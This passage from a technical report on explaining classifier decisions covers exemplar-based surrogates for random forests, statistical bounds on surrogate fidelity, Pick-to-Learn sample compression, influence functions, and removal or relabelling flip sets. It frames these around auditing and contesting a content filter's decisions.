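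Small exemplar sets are especially vulnerable to this problem. A method that selects exemplars to represent the whole training set gains most from those in the common class, so it may select very few from the rare class.

### Distance in a random forest

Karolczak and Stefanowski worked with tables of measurements, and their target model was a random forest. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each trained on a different random sample of the training data, and it outputs the label that most trees predict. Straight-line distance is awkward for such tables because it depends on the scale of each column and has no obvious meaning for categories such as ticket type.

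The forest itself offers another measure. Every tree sends an input to one of its leaves, and two inputs are similar if they often reach the same leaf. In its simplest form, the tree-space distance is

d(x, z) = 1 − (trees in which x and z reach the same leaf) / (all trees)

A forest of five trees can be trained on the six correctly labelled cases on the line. Each tree has a single boundary, with A below it and B above it. The boundaries differ because each tree is trained on a different sample of the cases. They are at 4.5, 5, 5, 5.25 and 6.5, so the majority vote changes from A to B at 5. The three A cases share a leaf in every tree, as do the three B cases, so the distance between any two cases with the same label is 0. An input at 6 shares a leaf with the B cases in four trees and with the A cases in one. Its distance is therefore 0.2 from every B case and 0.8 from every A case, and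 1-NN labels it B, as the forest does.

In this example, any pair of one A case and one B case reproduces the forest's decisions perfectly. With straight-line distance, the pair A3 and B10 would label the input at 6 as A. The exemplars are the same, so the improvement comes entirely from the choice of distance.

Real trees have many leaves, so two cases of the same class can be far apart, and the surrogate needs several exemplars per class. The surrogate must also run each new input through the target forest to find the closest exemplar. Some of its fidelity therefore comes from the forest's trees, and a reader who has only the exemplars cannot work out the label.

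### SM-A and A-PETE

Once there is a distance, the auditor can look for the cases that best represent the rest. A medoid is the member of a group whose total distance to the other members is smallest. The k-medoids problem is to find a set P of k training cases that minimises

f(P) = Σ min d(xᵢ, p)

where the minimum is over the exemplars p in P and the sum is over all training cases xᵢ. Set-cover selection only checks whether an exemplar lies within a fixed radius, whereas this sum counts how far away the closest one is. With straight-line distance, the sum favours the central pair A2 and B8.5 over the border pair A3 and B7. With the five-tree forest, it is 0 for both pairs, so the objective gives no reason to prefer either.

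Karolczak and Stefanowski compare three greedy methods, which differ mainly in how they divide the exemplars between classes and when they stop. G-KM selects the same fixed number in every class. SM-A, which Tan and colleagues published in 2020, considers all classes together and repeatedly adds the case that reduces the total most, until it reaches a number of exemplars the user chose in advance. A-PETE, which Karolczak and Stefanowski published in 2024, chooses the number automatically by stopping when the relative improvement falls below a threshold. For example, a threshold of 5% would end the search if the next exemplar would reduce the total only from 100 to 98.

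These methods all select cases by reducing distances, without counting how often the selected cases disagree with the forest. The assumption is that cases which share many leaves will usually get the same label from the forest. A separate test is needed to check whether the selected cases reproduce the forest's decisions.

### Fidelity on six data sets

Karolczak and Stefanowski ran this test on six public data sets with between 7 and 31 features. They trained a random forest on each, selected exemplars, and measured how often 1-NN with tree-space distance matched the forest's label on held-out cases. For comparison, they trained three simpler models on the forest's predictions: naive Bayes, which combines the evidence from each feature as if the features were independent; logistic regression, which uses a weighted sum of the features; and a decision tree up to 15 levels deep. The table gives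 fidelity in per cent.

| Data set | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression | Decision tree | SM-A | A-PETE | G-KM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apple Quality | 81.1 | 80.9 | 83.3 | 78.7 | 78.7 | 93.2 |
| Australia Rain | 85.9 | 93.2 | 83.5 | 89.3 | 93.0 | 95.6 |
| Breast Cancer | 94.7 | 93.9 | 92.1 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Diabetes | 89.0 | 89.0 | 81.8 | 88.3 | 90.3 | 90.9 |
| Passenger Satisfaction | 91.3 | 89.4 | 88.5 | 94.2 | 96.2 | 95.2 |
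| Wine Quality | 70.5 | 65.5 | 70.5 | 76.9 | 76.0 | 79.8 |

G-KM had higher fidelity than all three simple models on every data set. A-PETE beat the best of these models on four data sets, and SM-A did so on three. The results varied a good deal between data sets. On the wine data, even G-KM disagreed with the forest on about one case in five, which is too often to present its exemplars as a summary of the forest's decisions.

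The paper says only that the number of exemplars is much smaller than the training set, not how many were used for each figure, so the table can't show how few are needed to imitate a model faithfully. G-KM may have chosen better cases, or it may have kept more of them. G-KM also gives each class the same number of exemplars, which would help with rare classes, but the paper does not report agreement for each class.

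The experiment favours the exemplars in two other ways. The researchers chose the settings that gave the highest fidelity on the test cases, so the figures are probably somewhat optimistic. The surrogates' distance uses the forest's leaves, while the simple models had only the original features.

Karolczak and Stefanowski were mainly interested in a modified objective, with an added term meant to select exemplars that differ in which features matter most. They planned to use these exemplars in a display that highlights the features an input and its exemplar share. They tested the modified objective with two measures of feature importance, for a total of 36 comparisons with the original. Fidelity rose in 15, fell in 15 and stayed the same in 6. The largest gain was 7.7 percentage points and the largest loss was 17.6. They report a positive trend with a p-value of about 0.068, above the usual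 threshold of 0.05. An auditor who wants to use the modified version has reason to check its fidelity on their own data.

### Agreement with the model and accuracy on the task

A surrogate with high fidelity may still be bad at the target's task. Eshbaugh (2025) tested this in *Faithful to What?*, using networks that predict numbers and surrogates that are weighted sums of the input features. Eshbaugh measured agreement with R², which is 1 for a perfect match and 0 for predictions no better than always giving the average.

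On a set of medical insurance costs, the network predicted the true costs with an R² of 0.87, and a linear model trained directly on the costs reached 0.78. The linear surrogate, trained to imitate the network, matched the network's predictions with an R² of 0.92 but reached only 0.67 on the true costs, which is worse than the linear model trained directly on them.

Eshbaugh also trained a network on California house prices, using only the middle 80% of incomes. In that range, the linear surrogate had a fidelity score of about 0.65, and its typical error was larger than the network's (0.72 against 0.52). On the 10% of homes with the highest incomes, the surrogate's fidelity was about the same, but its error was smaller than the network's (0.84 against 0.93). The network was less accurate outside the range of its training data, and the fidelity score did not reflect this.

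These surrogates contain no exemplars, and fidelity is more closely tied to accuracy when the outputs are class labels. Wherever two classifiers give the same label, both are right or both are wrong, so their error rates can differ by no more than the share of inputs on which they disagree. If a filter has an error rate of 5% and its surrogate has 98% fidelity, the surrogate's error rate must be between 3% and 7%. But an auditor who reports only the 98% hasn't shown whether the filter makes good decisions, because a surrogate can match a very bad filter just as closely.

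### What fresh inputs can rule out

A measured fidelity of 100% means that the two models agreed on every input tested, but they could still differ on others. The more inputs tested, the rarer such disagreements are likely to be.

If the true rate of disagreement is p, the probability of seeing none on m independent inputs is (1 − p)^m. For 1,000 inputs and 99% confidence, the auditor looks for the rate at which a clean result would have only a 1% chance:

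(1 − p)^1000 = 0.01, so p = 1 − 0.01^(1/1000) ≈ 0.0046

With zero disagreements on 1,000 fresh inputs, the upper limit on the disagreement rate is about 0.46%. If the true rate were higher, the chance of seeing no disagreements in such a test would be less than 1%.

When the auditor finds k disagreements, the limit is the largest p for which the probability of k or fewer is still at least 1%:

Σ C(m, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)^(m−i) ≥ 0.01, summed over i from 0 to k

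where C(m, i) is the number of ways to choose i inputs out of m. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use this formula to compare a network with a surrogate. Some values at 99% confidence are:

| Fresh inputs | Disagreements found | Measured fidelity | Upper limit on disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0 | 100% | 4.5% |
| 1,000 | 0 | 100% | 0.46% |
| 1,000 | 1 | 99.9% | 0.66% |
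| 1,000 | 10 | 99% | 2.0% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 99% | 1.3% |

The perfect scores on the breast cancer data are less impressive than they seem. All the published fidelities for that data set are multiples of 1/114, which suggests a test set of 114 cases. Even with perfect agreement on 114 fresh cases, the models could still disagree on up to 4.0% of future ones. The researchers also used the test results to choose their settings, so this 4.0% limit does not strictly apply.

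The formula applies only if the test inputs played no part in choosing the exemplars, their number, the distance or any other setting. If an auditor tries 20 exemplar sets on the same 1,000 inputs and keeps one with no disagreements, that result is more likely to be due to chance than if the auditor had tested only one set. One simple correction is to divide the permitted 1% probability of error by 20, which raises the upper limit on the disagreement rate from 0.46% to 0.76%.

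Future inputs must also come from the same distribution as the test inputs. If senders start using new slang or reword their messages to get past the filter, a limit based on last month's messages no longer applies.

Even when both conditions hold, the limit applies to the average disagreement rate over all inputs. On a platform with a million messages a day, 0.46% is 4,600 messages. If the filter blocks 5% of messages, all 4,600 disagreements could fall among the 50,000 blocked ones, making up 9.2% of that group. An auditor who cares about blocked messages should therefore collect 1,000 fresh blocked ones and compute a separate limit for them.

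### Sample compression and Pick-to-Learn

Researchers can sometimes put an upper limit on a classifier's error rate without setting aside a test set, if a few of its training cases are enough to rebuild it. Nick Littlestone and Manfred Warmuth introduced this idea, called sample compression, in 1986. It requires a subset of the training cases and a fixed procedure that rebuilds the same classifier from that subset. The remaining training cases can then serve as a test, because the rebuilt classifier depends on them only through the choice of the subset.

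*Generalization Bounds via Meta-Learned Model Representations* (Leblanc, Bazinet and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the support vector machine, whose training algorithm produces the same classifier from the support vectors alone as from all the data. Rebuilding some classifiers also requires a little extra information, called a message. For instance, a rule that compares one feature with its value in a single training case can be rebuilt from that case plus a message that names the feature and the direction of the comparison.

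An ordinary neural network has no such subset, since every training case may have changed its weights. Pick-to-Learn, which Paccagnan, Campi and Garatti developed, trains a network in a way that creates one. Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2025), in *Sample Compression Unleashed*, describe these steps:

1. Start with an initial network and an empty set of retained cases.
2. Run the network on all the training cases outside the set, and find the one it predicts worst, meaning the one whose correct label gets the lowest probability.
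3. Add that case to the set, and train the network on the set.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the network gives every case outside the set a probability above one-half for its correct label.

Pick-to-Learn, like Hart's condensed nearest neighbour rule, adds cases that the current classifier gets wrong. Mislabelled cases are likely to be among the worst predicted, so both methods may retain many of them.

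Bazinet and colleagues tested the method on pairs of handwritten digits, using a small convolutional network. The table gives percentages averaged over five runs. The last column gives results for the same kind of network trained in the usual way on all the cases.

| Digits | Training cases retained | Test error with Pick-to-Learn | Test error with all cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 8 | 0.87 | 0.25 | 0.22 |
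| 1 and 7 | 0.72 | 0.38 | 0.17 |
| 2 and 3 | 1.61 | 0.27 | 0.16 |
| 4 and 9 | 2.23 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| 5 and 6 | 1.15 | 0.47 | 0.30 |

For the digits 0 and 8, the retained set had about 92 of 10,597 images, few enough to print on one page. The hardest pair, 4 and 9, needed about 240. Stopping early reduced the sets further. For 1 and 7, a network trained on about 50 images misclassified only 0.48% of the test images.

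The researchers also trained DistilBERT, a language model with 66 million weights, to tell positive from negative product reviews. They stopped training before it labelled all the remaining reviews correctly. By then it had retained 0.79% of the training reviews, and its test error was 5.6%, compared with 4.2% for ordinary training.

These sets are much smaller than most of the sets left by pruning, but unlike a 1-NN rule, a Pick-to-Learn network does not use its retained cases after training. The 92 images determine its decisions only in combination with the network's design, its initial weights, the training algorithm and every random choice made during training. Running 1-NN on the same 92 images, or training another network on them, could therefore produce a different classifier.

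Some of the information also comes from outside the retained cases. DistilBERT had already learned from a large body of text before it saw any of the reviews. In a test with all ten digits, the researchers first trained the network on a separate part of the data, and Pick-to-Learn then retained another 1.13%. The retained images alone would not reproduce that network, because the earlier training also shaped its weights.

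### Random subsets and selected subsets

A Pick-to-Learn network is a classifier in its own right, but it can also serve as a surrogate for a network that someone has trained in the usual way. In *Bound to Disagree*, Bazinet and colleagues use such surrogates to limit the error rate of an unchanged target:

error of target ≤ error of surrogate + rate of disagreement

Sample compression theory gives an upper limit on the surrogate's error, and unlabelled inputs give one on its disagreement with the target. The researchers applied this to a convolutional network for handwritten digits (MNIST) and a ResNet18 for CIFAR-10. Each surrogate had the same design as its target but was trained on only part of the data. These subsets were chosen at random, by Pick-to-Learn, or by one of three methods that select informative or varied cases. The table gives the resulting limits on the target's error,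 in per cent, at 99% confidence.

| Cases used to train the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 1.79 | 17.36 |
| Pick-to-Learn | 3.90 | 57.13 |
| Best of the other selection methods | 21.50 | 81.72 |
| Target's measured test error, for comparison | 0.50 | 5.84 |

Random subsets gave by far the tightest limits, mainly because a random choice does not depend on what the cases contain. Every training case left out is then a fresh test case for the surrogate, and the simple formula for fresh inputs applies. A selection method uses all the cases and may pick a subset that happens to do well on the others, so the limit has to allow for every subset the method could have picked.

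The 0-and-8 network made no mistakes on the 10,505 images outside its retained set. If the 92 retained images had been chosen at random, the upper limit on its error rate would be about 0.04%. But Pick-to-Learn selected them, and a limit that holds for all of the more than 10^200 ways to choose 92 images out of 10,597 is 5.0%. A formula designed for Pick-to-Learn accounts for how the method selects cases and lowers the limit to 1.04%.

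Random subsets also trained good surrogates. Bazinet and colleagues cite an earlier comparison in which random selection was a very competitive way to choose training data for networks. But the random and selected subsets were as large as 20% of the MNIST data and 50% of CIFAR-10, and half of CIFAR-10 is too much for a person to read as an explanation.

The sum also tends to overstate the target's error. If the surrogate mislabels an image that the target labels correctly, that image counts once as a surrogate error and again as a disagreement. The researchers also chose the surrogates whose own error had the tightest limits, without considering how well those surrogates imitated the target. The table therefore does not rank random and selected subsets by fidelity.

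An auditor doesn't have to choose exemplars at random. The large penalty arises when the same training data are used both to select the cases and to test the surrogate. If the auditor fixes the exemplar set first and then compares the surrogate with the target on fresh inputs, the limit of 0.46% for 1,000 inputs without a disagreement applies however the set was chosen. The fresh inputs don't need labels, and not many are needed. In Bazinet and colleagues' MNIST experiment, the limits fluctuated widely with fewer than about 1,000 inputs and improved only slightly with more.

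## Would the decision change if the cited cases had been left out of training?

A surrogate can agree with a filter on nearly every message even if the surrogate's exemplars did not affect what the filter learned. An operator who tells a sender that three training messages caused her to be blocked is making a claim about training, and the direct test is to retrain the filter without those messages. Few operators could do this for every complaint, so researchers have looked for ways to estimate the result and to find the cases whose removal would reverse a decision.

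### The effect of removing one case or several

Let D be the training data, and let f be a number that describes one prediction, such as the probability of "harmful" that a filter gives a particular message. The removal effect of a group of training cases S is

R(S) = f(model trained on D without S) − f(model trained on D)

For a single case, S has one member. If the probability of "harmful" falls from 0.70 to 0.45 when the filter trains without two messages, the removal effect of that pair is −0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, the label also changes from "harmful" to "not harmful". A fall from 0.95 to 0.60 is a larger effect, but the message stays blocked because 0.60 is still above the threshold.

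Testing cases one at a time can be misleading, as the six cases on the line (A1, A2, A3, B7, B8.5 and B10) show. 1-NN labels an input at 4.2 as A, because A3 is closest. In the table below, f, the lead of class A, is the input's distance to the nearest B minus its distance to the nearest A. The label is A whenever f is positive.

| Cases deleted | Nearest A left | Nearest B left | Lead of A | Removal effect | Label |
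|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | A3, at 1.2 | B7, at 2.8 | 1.6 | | A |
| A1 | A3, at 1.2 | B7, at 2.8 | 1.6 | 0 | A |
| A2 | A3, at 1.2 | B7, at 2.8 | 1.6 | 0 | A |
| A3 | A2, at 2.2 | B7, at 2.8 | 0.6 | −1.0 | A |
| A2 and A3 | A1, at 3.2 | B7, at 2.8 | −0.4 | −2.0 | B |
| A2, A3 and B7 | A1, at 3.2 | B8.5, at 4.3 | 1.1 | −0.5 | A |

Deleting any single case leaves the label unchanged. The decision claim is true of A3, which alone determines the label, but without A3, A2 would have produced the same label. Deleting a B case can only help class A. An investigator who deleted each case in turn might therefore conclude that no training case was responsible for the decision. Deleting A2 and A3 together does change the label, so they form a flip set, a set of training cases whose removal before training would change the label of a particular input. It is the smallest flip set for this input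 and the only one with two cases.

The effects of removing cases one at a time don't add up to the effect of removing them together. Removing A2 alone leaves the lead unchanged and removing A3 alone lowers it by 1.0, but removing both lowers it by 2.0. Removing another case can also undo a flip, as in the last row of the table, where adding B7 to the flip set brings the label back to A.

Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, proved that both things happen in linear regression, which fits a weighted sum of features to the data. They call them amplification and cancellation. Amplification is easiest to see with identical copies of a case. If the data contain c copies, and each has leverage h (a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a case pulls the fitted model towards itself), then

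effect of removing all c copies = c(1 − h) / (1 − ch) × effect of removing one

If the training data contains three copies of a case, each with a leverage of 0.3, removing all three has 21 times the effect of removing one. People who post abuse often copy and paste it, so a content filter's training data could easily contain groups of copies like this.

### A fixed reference set and a retrained network

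The removal effects on the line are exact because 1-NN has nothing to retrain. When a k-NN rule uses a network's embeddings, a deleted case can still affect the decision if the network was trained on it, because that training shaped the embeddings.

Suppose a network learned from two training messages that a new slang word is an insult. Deleting them from the reference set doesn't undo this, since the network still places other messages with that word close to harmful ones. Retraining the network without the two messages might undo it, but would also move the embeddings of all the other messages, so the message being classified could end up with different neighbours.

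"Removing a case" can mean deleting it from the reference set, refitting only the network's last layer without it, or retraining the whole network without it. A sender who asks what would have happened if the platform had never used certain messages is asking about retraining the whole network. The other two methods require much less computation, and most published flip sets come from them.

A flip set for one model may fail for another trained on the same data. For example, the rule that compares an input with the two class averages learns averages of 2 and 8.5 from the cases on the line, which puts its boundary at 5.25. Removing A2 and A3 lowers the A average from 2 to 1 and moves the boundary to 4.75, so the rule still labels the input at 4.2 as A, although the same removal changes the label 1-NN gives. A flip set that an auditor finds for a nearest-neighbour surrogate may likewise fail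 for the network it imitates.

### Influence functions

Influence functions estimate removal effects without retraining. Statisticians developed them in the 1970s, and Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang brought them into machine learning in 2017. Training looks for the weights that minimise the average loss, a measure of how badly the model fits the training cases. Each of the N cases has a weight of 1/N in that average, and removing a case reduces its weight to zero. An influence function works out how the model would start to change as that weight falls, and assumes that it keeps changing at the same rate:

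1. For each removed case z, compute the gradient of its loss, ∇ℓ(z), which gives the direction and rate at which changing the model's weights would raise that loss.
2. Multiply by the inverse of the Hessian H, a table of numbers that describes the curvature of the average loss. The estimated change is large in directions where the average loss is nearly flat, because the other cases hardly resist it.
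3. Multiply by ∇f, the rate at which the prediction changes with the model's weights.

Together these steps give

R(S) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f · H⁻¹ · Σ ∇ℓ(z), summed over the cases in S

The average of the three A cases, which is 2, gives a small test of the estimated effect of removing cases. It is the number a that minimises the average of ½(a − x)² over the cases x. Each case has gradient a − x and curvature 1, so the estimated change in the average when a case is removed is (2 − x)/3. For A3 the estimate is −0.33, but the average actually falls to 1.5, a change of −0.5. For A2 the estimated and true changes are both 0. For A2 and A3 together, the estimate is still −0.33, but the true change is −1.

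Each estimate is exactly right or has the right direction, but the estimate for A3 is too small and the one for the pair is much too small. Hu and colleagues show that in linear regression the estimate for a single case is too small by a factor of 1/(1 − h), where h is the case's leverage. The shortfall is therefore worst for unusual cases with high leverage, which are often the ones an investigator most wants to find. With tens of thousands of training cases, most single cases have very low leverage and the factor is close to 1, but estimates for groups of similar cases can still have large errors.

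The formula estimates a group's effect by adding up the estimates for its members. This is wrong in general, but *Rescaled Influence Functions* (2025) points out that adding makes it easy to search for an influential group of a given size, by taking the cases with the largest individual estimates. An exact search has to compare all possible groups, which *Finding Most Influential Sets* (2026) describes as infeasible even for moderate data sets. A filter trained on 50,000 messages has about 1.25 billion pairs of messages, and each pair would need its own retraining run.

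### Early tests in deep networks

The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training has reached it. Logistic regression meets this condition if training includes a penalty on large weights, but neural networks usually don't.

In *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) compared influence estimates with the results of actual retraining. They used the Spearman correlation, which is 1 if two methods rank the training cases in the same order and about 0 if the rankings are unrelated. For a tiny network trained on flower measurements, the correlation was 0.97 with weight decay, which penalises large weights during training, and 0.51 without it. In another test, it fell from 0.82 to 0.56 as they widened the network from 8 units to 50. It also fell in deeper networks and varied with the input they chose to explain.

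These tests were fairly easy. For the flower data, the researchers ranked only the most influential sixth of the training cases, and they began each retraining run from the finished weights instead of from scratch. On ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs, retraining itself gave noisy results, so a poor match there could come from errors in the estimate or from noise in the retraining results.

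Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, traced the mismatch to five sources. Three of them were responsible for most of it:

- Retraining from new random weights can reach a different solution from retraining that starts at the finished weights.
- The practical calculation includes a term called damping, which keeps the estimated weights close to the original ones.
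- Developers often stop training before the loss reaches its lowest point. Retraining then also shows the effect of training for longer, which has nothing to do with the removed case.

The other two sources are errors in the calculation, and for most networks they were at least ten times smaller. Bae and colleagues conclude that influence functions estimate fairly accurately how the finished network would change if it had to fit one case less well while keeping its predictions much the same, which is different from leaving the case out of training. They call this quantity the proximal Bregman response function. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) adopted the same interpretation for large language models.

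Developers can use that answer to look for mislabelled cases. It is less useful to a sender contesting a decision, because she wants to know what a filter trained without the cited case would decide, and the estimate only describes a small adjustment to a filter trained with it.

### Attribution research since 2025

*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, still describes the original formula's results in practice as poor. Researchers have recently changed what they try to estimate and how they check their estimates.

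The same data can give different models with different random seeds, so in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025) study how removing a case changes the whole range of outcomes over many training runs. Removing some cases greatly changes that range without necessarily changing the average. For example, a filter might give a message a harm probability of 0.4 in every run, but without a certain training case, give it 0.1 in half the runs and 0.7 in the other half. The average is still 0.4, but half of the filters now block the message. Mlodozeniec and colleagues also derive influence functions from this approach without assuming that the training loss has a single lowest point, which gives a new reason to expect these functions to work in deep networks.

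Measuring such effects takes a lot of computation. Suppose the random seed alone moves a probability by 5 percentage points (one standard deviation), and removing a case moves it by 1 point. With 50 runs on the full data and 50 without the case, the standard error of the difference is 5 × √(2/50), or 1 point, which is as large as the effect. Starting both runs of a pair from the same weights and showing them the data in the same order can cancel some of the noise. *LoRIF* (2026) used this design on a small language model, GPT2-small, with only 1,024 training sequences. Testing 50 removals with 50 seeds still took 2,550 training runs.

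For groups, Heo, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Aware Influence Functions for Group Attribution*, add a second term to the estimate:

R(S) ≈ (1/N) · ∇f · u + (1/2N²) · u · H_f · u

Here u is H⁻¹ Σ ∇ℓ(z), the combined shift from the original formula, and H_f is the curvature of f. The new term accounts for whether the cases push the prediction in similar directions. Heo and colleagues retrained models without groups of very similar cases, for six combinations of data set and model, and measured the change in average test loss. The original formula ranked the groups well on handwritten digits but had almost no correlation with the true effects in the harder settings. The added term improved the correlation in all six combinations, by up to 0.67.

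The term corrects only for curvature in f, and the shift u is still a simple sum. In the A-average example, f is the average itself and has no curvature, so the corrected estimate for A2 and A3 would still be −0.33 instead of −1. The experiments also used average loss over many test inputs, which is much steadier than the label of one message.

In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) checked whether text identified as influential has anything to do with the behaviour it is supposed to explain. They trained language models similar to GPT-2 on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without all the sentences containing a particular grammatical construction or fact. If only the model that saw those sentences preferred "The boy hurt himself" to "The boy hurt herself", for instance, they could treat the sentences as the source of the preference. They then tested whether three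 kinds of influence estimate ranked those sentences highly.

The highly ranked examples were relevant on average, but they did not always contain the construction or fact itself. The number of relevant examples, and the way in which they were relevant, depended on the setting. Sindlinger and colleagues also cite an earlier study of models with 7 and 35 billion weights, in which documents supporting a fact were among the 500 most influential in only 30 to 55% of cases.

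These tests give some support for using influence estimates to find relevant groups of cases, but little for using them to prove that one training message caused a particular block. *Groups Don't Move as One* (2026) warns against treating the estimates as definitive evidence about individual examples, especially in sensitive settings. An operator can use the estimates to choose which cases to test, then retrain the classifier without those cases.

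### Flip sets found by removal

Yang, Jain and Wallace (2023), in *How Many and Which Training Points Would Need to be Removed*, followed this procedure for logistic regression, a model simple enough to retrain for each test. They represented texts either as word counts or as embeddings from BERT, a pretrained language model. For each test input, their first algorithm estimates how removing each training case would change the predicted probability. It sorts the cases by how far their removal would push the prediction towards the other label, then adds up the estimates from the top until the predicted probability would cross the threshold. A second algorithm updates the model's weights as if that set had been removed, re-estimates the effects, and searches for a smaller flip set within the first. The researchers then retrained the model without the set to check whether the label changed.

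In *Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction*, Yang, Xu and Yu (2023) later did the same for relabelling, which keeps the cases in the training data but gives them the opposite label. The table gives both papers' results for logistic regression. Percentages are shares of the test inputs, and the removal results come from the second algorithm. Yang, Xu and Yu did not test the emotion task.

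| Task and features | Training cases | Removal set found (%) | Removal changed the label (%) | Average removal set | Relabelling set found (%) | Relabelling changed the label (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Movie reviews, words | 6,920 | 78 | 78 | 151 | 100 | 72 |
| Movie reviews, BERT | 6,920 | 79 | 72 | 303 | 100 | 73 |
| Essay grades, words | 11,678 | 12 | 11 | 134 | 77 | 40 |
| Essay grades, BERT | 11,678 | 9 | 8 | 135 | 76 | 39 |
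| Emotions, words | 9,025 | 91 | 91 | 345 | | |
| Emotions, BERT | 9,025 | 83 | 71 | 327 | | |
| Hate speech, words | 9,632 | 67 | 60 | 415 | 99 | 87 |
| Hate speech, BERT | 9,632 | 53 | 44 | 239 | 99 | 86 |
| Tweets, words | 18,000 | 99 | 91 | 177 | 100 | 75 |
| Tweets, BERT | 18,000 | 90 | 68 | 569 | 100 | 68 |

Removing the sets proposed by the removal algorithm usually changed the label, though with BERT embeddings about a quarter of the sets for tweets failed to do so. The sets averaged between about 1% and 4% of the training data. Even a small percentage can be far too much for a student to read when it amounts to 134 essays. Many inputs had much smaller sets, with only tens of cases. Some confident predictions also had small sets, so a high probability does not guarantee that a decision is robust to small changes in the data.

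The essay results were the weakest for both methods. Only a tenth of the essays had the top grade, and the removal algorithm rarely found a set whose estimated effect was large enough to change the prediction. Such sets may still exist, because the search adds up the estimated effects of individual cases, and that sum can underestimate the effect of removing them together.

### Flip sets found by relabelling

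Relabelling cases can change a decision with fewer cases than removing them, because it takes support away from one class and gives it to the other. For the input at 4.2, relabelling A3 as B is enough to make 1-NN predict B, whereas removal needs two cases. Yang, Xu and Yu report that relabelling can flip a prediction with a smaller set of cases than removal, often less than 2% of the training data.

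"Relabeling Minimal Training Subset to Flip a Prediction" claims in its abstract that relabelling fewer than 2% of the training cases can "always" change a prediction, but the paper's tests don't support this. Relabelling and retraining changed between 39% and 87% of the predictions, depending on the task, and 49% on an additional set of loan records. For movie reviews and tweets, the algorithm almost always found a set of cases to relabel, but about three in ten of those sets failed to change the prediction after retraining.

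They also tried the method on data with known errors, which they created by deliberately mislabelling 1,000 messages in the hate-speech dataset. They then looked for test messages that the model had misclassified. In one example, the model labelled a harmless sentence about people who pay wages as hate speech, and relabelling a single training message would have corrected the error. That message was just the word "Worker.", which they had mislabelled as hate.

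In another experiment, the researchers gave each loan applicant an arbitrary tag, X or Y, and falsely marked 90% of the qualified applicants with tag X as having defaulted. They then found relabelling sets for the applicants the model misclassified. On average, the false records made up 60% of the set for applicants with tag X, but only 23% for those with tag Y. These sets can therefore help reveal where a bias came from, although the researchers had planted a very strong one in this experiment.

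### The wrapper-box experiments

Su and colleagues looked for flip sets in their wrapper boxes, the simple classifiers they built on a language model's embeddings. They removed only training cases with the predicted label, in order of closeness, until the prediction changed, and then tried to shrink the removed set. For k-NN, with k = 5, this means deleting the closest supporting cases one at a time and recounting the votes.

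They compared this with the two removal algorithms of Yang, Jain and Wallace, which they ran on logistic regression with the same DeBERTa embeddings. Coverage is the share of test inputs for which a method proposed a set. Correctness is the share of test inputs for which a method proposed a set and removing that set changed the label. The median size includes only sets whose removal changed the label.

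| Task | Classifier and method | Coverage (%) | Correctness (%) | Median size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ToxiGen | Logistic regression, first algorithm | 27.45 | 27.13 | 51 |
| ToxiGen | Logistic regression, second algorithm | 27.45 | 26.49 | 33 |
| ToxiGen | Decision tree | 12.02 | 12.02 | 24 |
| ToxiGen | L-means | 100 | 100 | 6,377 |
| ToxiGen | k-NN | 100 | 100 | 211 |
| e-SNLI | Logistic regression, first algorithm | 89.83 | 0.39 | 76,446.5 |
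| e-SNLI | Logistic regression, second algorithm | 89.83 | 0.11 | 2 |
| e-SNLI | Decision tree | 3.23 | 3.23 | 89 |
| e-SNLI | L-means | 100 | 100 | 140,523 |
| e-SNLI | k-NN | 100 | 100 | 77.5 |

The perfect scores of k-NN, which Su and colleagues call the clear winner, follow from the design. Deleting every case with the predicted label must change a k-NN decision, and the program checks the actual label after each deletion. The decision tree scored low because the search covered only the cases in one leaf. L-means needed thousands of removals because nearly all the cases in most of its clusters belong to one class.

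The comparison on e-SNLI is uneven as well. Yang, Jain and Wallace designed their algorithms for two classes, and e-SNLI has three. The median of 2 for their second algorithm covers only about 11 inputs, 0.11% of the 9,824 test pairs. On ToxiGen, nearly all the sets these algorithms proposed did work, and they were much smaller than those for k-NN. These sizes are not directly comparable either, because the sets came from a different classifier and the algorithms found one for only about a quarter of the inputs.

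None of these experiments retrained the language model, as Su and colleagues acknowledge. Perfect correctness therefore means that removal always changed the wrapper box's decision. It does not show what DeBERTa would have done if it had been trained without the 211 statements.

### Using a flip set to contest a decision

A flip set gives a person who contests a decision something specific to dispute. In one of Yang, Jain and Wallace's examples, a human grader gave a student's essay about a cyclist the top grade, but the model graded it lower. Removing one training essay, about the mood of a memoir, would have changed the model's result, and the student could reasonably argue that this essay had nothing to do with hers. In another example, the model labelled a positive film review that mentioned sex and drugs as negative because of one negative training review that also mentioned them.

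Many decisions, including correct ones, have a flip set, so having one is not evidence of a mistake. With 1-NN, deleting every case of the predicted class always changes the decision. The strength of the argument for a review depends on how small the set is and whether its members belong in the training data. Yang, Jain and Wallace stress that influential cases may be perfectly good, so a person has to judge them. If the only case in a flip set is mislabelled, the sender has a strong argument for a review. If the set contains 211 correctly labelled messages, she has mainly learned that the decision has broad support.

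There may also be several flip sets for the same decision. Suppose 5-NN blocks a message, and 213 harmful messages are closer to it than the third-closest harmless one. The vote changes once only two of the 213 remain, so any 211 of them form a smallest flip set, and there are 22,578 ways to choose them. An operator could show the sender a set that leaves out the two most doubtful messages. If a model's training involves chance, a different seed may also give a different flip set.

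Flip sets can also be very different from the most similar cases. For an input at 4.6, the closest training case is A3, and the rule that compares class averages gives the label A. Removing A3 moves the boundary only from 5.25 to 5, so the label stays A. Removing B8.5 and B10, the two cases farthest from the input, lowers the B average to 7 and the boundary to 4.5, which changes the label to B. The smallest flip set here contains no cases similar to the input, and both its members are labeled B, the same label the input gets when they are removed.

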